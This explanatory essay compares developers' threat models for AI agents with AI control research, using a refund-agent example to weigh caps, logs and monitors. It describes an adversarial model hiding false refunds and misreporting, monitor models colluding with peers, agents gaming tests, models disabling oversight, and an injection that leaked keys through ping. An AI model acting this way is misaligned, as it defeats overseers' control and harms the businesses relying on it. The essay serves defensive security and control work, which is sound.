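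The comparison with employees has limits. A company can check an employee's references and threaten dismissal or prosecution, but it has no obvious equivalent for a model. Requiring two employees to sign every large payment means a thief usually needs an accomplice, but two copies of one model may both approve the same bad payment without conspiring. Limited permissions and independent logs therefore work for models better than deterrence and second signatures do.

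### What the stronger assumption adds once access is limited

Cohen's argument implies that developers need not decide why an agent might misbehave, because the same safeguards are needed whatever the reason. This is true of limits on access, such as the shop's $15,000 daily cap, but less true of checks that rely on information from a model.

Suppose the shop uses one model for three jobs: paying refunds, flagging suspicious refunds, and writing a weekly report for the manager. Each job has only the access it needs. Legitimate refunds come to about $9,000 a day, so false refunds could reach $6,000 a day, or $42,000 a week, without exceeding the cap. A developer who expects only occasional mistakes would rely on the flagging job to catch many of these refunds and on the weekly report to show the increase. If the model were adversarial, it could leave the false refunds unflagged and blame the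 increase on a faulty batch of kettles.

The stronger assumption, that the model itself may be an adversary, would lead the developer to use a different company's model to flag refunds and ordinary code to calculate the totals in the report. Neither change reduces anyone's access. Nadella's principle of model diversity also favors using different models, although he justifies it without assuming that models are malicious.

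Treating the model as a possible adversary also matters when it has no tools. If the shop asks a model which kettle supplier to use, the model can do harm by giving bad advice that staff follow. The only protection is to check the advice against independent evidence, such as return rates from the shop's own records.

If a coding agent helped to write a safeguard, such as the daily cap, a developer who suspects the model should also have a person read that code and should test it separately. Cohen keeps NanoClaw to about 3,000 lines so that a competent developer can review it in an afternoon, and says OpenClaw has about 400,000. Cohen's stated reason is that vulnerabilities go unnoticed in complex code, but a small codebase would also make it harder for a model to hide one on purpose.

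### What it costs, and whether a buyer can test for it

The drawbacks of treating the model as a possible adversary depend on how broadly the developer applies that assumption. GitHub describes keeping secrets from agents as a fundamental trade-off between security and utility. Many coding agents are designed to have full access to the computer they run on and break in a simple container, so GitHub built a more permissive mode that still controls their access to files and the network.

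A second model from another provider costs money and gives another company access to the data. Magpie's maintainers limit what they share by sending outside reviewers only code changes they already plan to publish. The shop's refunds include customers' names and addresses, so its code would have to remove those before sending anything to a second provider.

Checking only the important actions reduces false alarms. If the second model wrongly flagged 1% of the shop's 180 daily refunds, staff would have about two extra cases a day, compared with about 100 if it screened every ticket.

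Developers' attention may be the scarcer resource. A small team has its priorities wrong if it spends a month preparing for an adversarial model while its agent still has the former manager's login. Suspicion also has no natural stopping point, since a developer who suspects the model might also suspect the provider, the agent software and the computer underneath. Every developer has to trust something, and a threat model is more useful when it includes a list of what is trusted. GitHub trusts the hardware and the software that isolates its agents, and Magpie trusts the model provider.

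The strongest objection is that a buyer can hardly test whether a model is adversarial. If a model misbehaved on one day in 1,000, chosen at random, a 30-day trial would miss it about 97% of the time. A model that misbehaved only after the shop raised its limits would pass every trial run before then. Most buyers, unlike the provider, cannot examine the model's training and internal workings, so even those who heed Nadella's sound warning about assurances have no good way to check the model itself.

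The buyer can test the safeguards instead. The shop could connect a fake payment system and replace the model with a script that submits plausible false refunds and writes reassuring reports about them. It could then measure how long staff take to notice. If they notice nothing for a week, the shop has found a gap that could cost it up to $42,000. An attacker who hijacked an otherwise trustworthy model could use the same gap.

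## How does this practice relate to AI control research?

AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against the people who run it, and look for ways to get useful work from it without letting it do serious harm. Application developers usually assume only that the model will make mistakes or that an outsider will fool it. Both groups restrict what the model can do. They differ mainly in which evidence they trust, because a model that works against its developer may also have written the log or explanation that the developer relies on.

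### What the two have in common

Neither application threat modeling nor AI control research relies on the model's good intentions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, comes close to covering both approaches. It treats the model as untrusted and "neither assumes nor excludes" misaligned aims. The goal is to block forbidden actions whatever their cause.

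The paper also warns that the model might attack the program that checks its requests. That program must therefore handle any request safely, just as an operating system must handle a hostile program. Suppose the shop has already paid $14,950 in refunds today and the agent sends two $50 requests at the same instant. If the payment code checks both against the $15,000 cap before recording either, it approves both and the total reaches $15,050. Testing only one request at a time would not reveal this flaw.

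*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows that the model could be adversarial, but it mostly studies models that attackers can steer. Its eleven main cases come from attacks by outsiders, and it leaves deception by the model out of scope.

Application developers and AI control researchers distrust the model for different reasons. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that even a perfectly aligned model would follow a helpful-sounding instruction from an attacker, because the text alone does not show who has authority to give it. Developers therefore need to limit what even an aligned model can do. Control researchers are concerned that the model itself may be misaligned, so they would want limits even if no outsider could fool it.

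Application developers and AI control researchers also both keep records and plan for failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs, being able to restore an earlier working version, and automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In one of their scenarios, a customer support system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on uses those old permissions to access customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request would make this harder for the attacker, and would also hinder a model that tried to use leftover access for its own ends.

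### Where their assumptions differ

| Question | Typical developer's threat model | AI control research |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm? | A mistake or an outsider | Possibly the model's own aims |
| Do failures happen together? | Mistakes mostly don't, though an attacker can repeat an attack | Possibly, when it suits the model |
| Does the model hide them? | Only if an attacker's text tells it to | Possibly |
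| How large is the loss? | Whatever the application can lose | Possibly too large to recover from |
| What can people inspect or change? | Prompts, tools, permissions and records | At a laboratory, also the model's training and internal workings |

An outsider has to attack through something the model reads, so a developer can look for the entry points. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a threat that has no entry point because it comes from the agent itself, whose training has given it a subtly wrong version of its goals. The survey calls this the "agentic insider threat" and points out that catalogues organised by type of attack misclassify it.

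The survey also says that no test before release can detect such an agent. This is true only by definition, because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves only in use. A real model with the wrong goals might well fail a test. The survey's advice to monitor agents in use is still sound, since no set of tests covers every situation an agent will encounter.

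The shop's response to one failure depends on whether failures happen together. If it caught one of 50 clerks stealing, it could suspend that clerk and carry on, but if it learns that one of 50 copies of a model paid a false refund on purpose, it has reason to suspect the other 49 and must be ready to stop using all 50 at once. If staff took over, one person could pay the day's 180 refunds in about six hours, at two minutes each, but reading all 10,000 tickets at that speed would take more than 40 people. A realistic plan is therefore to take away the refund tool and leave the model sorting tickets, where it can do less harm.

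A second model is also a weak check if it tends to side with the agent. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, the computer scientist Dawn Song warns that oversight fails if a monitoring model doesn't report problems because it is "protecting its peer". Using a different company's model might not prevent this.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) list research in which models lied about their actions or tried to disable oversight. They acknowledge that behaviour in controlled, adversarial tests doesn't show that models will act this way in use. Developers have another reason to doubt an agent's account of itself, because OWASP (2025) warns that confident, polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions. A developer who worries about an adversarial model would doubt the refund agent's explanation every time,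 not only when a stranger's text is in the context window.

The size of the possible loss determines how often a safeguard can be allowed to fail. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 uses. If each failure costs a shop a $50 refund, the average cost is half a cent per use, which the shop can ignore. The same failure rate would be unacceptable if each failure revealed the name of a covert agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who had access to the identities of covert agents. Such names can't be made secret again once they are revealed, so the people responsible can't improve the safeguard by trial and error.

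Losses on that scale are a concern outside AI laboratories too. Pistillo and colleagues address government agencies and contractors that use models, and report that models now run on classified US military networks. A contractor that builds a document search tool for such a network is an application developer, though its possible losses are closer to those that control researchers worry about. Their memo's claim that models pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders overstates the similarity, because a fault in a model may affect every office that uses it, while a disloyal analyst has only one person's access.

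If a laboratory suspects one of its models, it can retrain the model, study its internal activity and read its full reasoning. An application developer can only change the prompt, the tools and the permissions, or switch to another supplier.

The shop does have one advantage because its agent has a narrow job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. A general-purpose agent takes on new tasks in ordinary language, so its permissions have to change as it works, and nobody has a reliable way to check that they match what the user meant. The refund agent is more like the phone app. A laboratory that uses agents to write and run research code would find it much harder to list every permitted action and would have to rely more on monitoring the agents.

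### Three safeguards on one refund

Suppose the agent asks to refund $50 for a broken kettle. The payment code's limits, a filter on incoming tickets and a staff member could each stop a wrongful payment, but they depend on different assumptions.

Bhattarai and Vu describe a limit enforced by code as a function, σ, which takes the proposed action, its details and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the shop has already refunded $14,980 today, then:

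σ(refund, $50, $14,980 paid today) = deny

The payment would bring the total to $15,030, over the cap. Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that nothing the model writes can make a denied action happen. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions that the code is correct and that every action passes through it. It is still useful because it holds regardless of the model's motives.

A gap in the code undoes that guarantee. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent put secret keys in the address it gave to `ping`, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. An adversarial model could have done this without hidden instructions.

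The limit also has to rely on facts that the model didn't supply. The payment code can add up the day's refunds from its own records. But suppose another rule allows refunds above $20 only if a box marked "damage confirmed" is ticked, and the model ticks the box. Ordinary code enforces that rule, but the decision still depends on the model's claim that the damage was confirmed.

The filter helps only if somebody planted text in the ticket. It does not prevent a refund that the agent misjudged or that an adversarial model issued deliberately.

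If the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, such as "photo shows a cracked spout, order confirmed", human approval depends on the agent being honest. The reviewer may notice an honest mistake, such as the wrong product in the summary, but probably won't detect a deliberate false refund without also seeing the photo and the order record.

### Has either field influenced the other?

Control research has borrowed from security. In March 2025 Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, spoke about insider threats and how the lessons might apply to AI control (Kelly, 2025, *Control & Computer Security*). He covered vetting people before hiring them, monitoring them afterwards and planning for incidents. A month later *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) examined what organisations could learn from personnel security about harmful AI insiders. Axios describes Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its own agents as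 borrowing from cybersecurity.

There is less evidence that control research has influenced developers. OWASP's guide to agent threats refers readers to work by Anthropic and OpenAI in its entry on misaligned and deceptive behaviour, so research from AI labs has reached developers' guidance. But that reference is about how models might misbehave, and it doesn't show that developers adopted any safeguard because control researchers recommended it. The name of OWASP's Agent Control Standard isn't evidence of a link either, because security engineers have long used "control" to mean any safeguard.

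Practitioners also have their own reasons for containing a model. In OWASP's 2026 announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity advises companies to limit what a "fooled agent" can reach. This leads to many of the same restrictions as AI control research, though he does not suggest there that the agent has aims of its own.

Much of the similarity comes from older ideas that both fields inherited. Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege in 1975. Bhattarai and Vu cite them, along with work from 1972 on programs that check every request. A developer and a control researcher who both restrict a model's permissions may be following the same earlier advice, without having influenced each other.

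### Which security practices carry over?

Narrow permissions, spending caps, logs the model can't edit, and ways to undo its actions or switch it off can also be used against an adversarial model, because none of them depends on knowing why the model misbehaved.

Practices that depend on finding an attacker mostly do not carry over to AI control, because blocking a suspicious customer or removing a planted document does not change a model that has its own aims. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally. These scores have the same weakness as gradual deployment, since an agent that behaves normally while waiting for an opportunity could keep a perfect score.

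Programmes for managing human insiders need more adaptation to cover models. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most US government rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so the rules may not apply to models. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will be used, monitoring them continuously and adding limits in case both fail. These recommendations fit the work of Apollo Research, which tests AI models and employs Pistillo, Stix and one of their two co-authors.

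Models are easier to test than people. Kelly notes that adversarial testing works well on systems but raises legal and ethical problems with people, including concerns about entrapment. The shop could leave a fake payroll file within the agent's reach on 1,000 test tickets and see whether it opens the file. It would be hard to justify testing a clerk this way. The shop would learn something important if the agent opened the file, but an agent that never opens it may have recognised the test.

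Even reliable limits don't prevent a model from doing harm through permitted actions, as Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge of their own design. The refund agent could still issue a false refund that stays within every limit. The shop could require customers to send back the broken kettle before it pays. The returned kettle wouldn't show who broke it, but it would be evidence the model couldn't have written itself.
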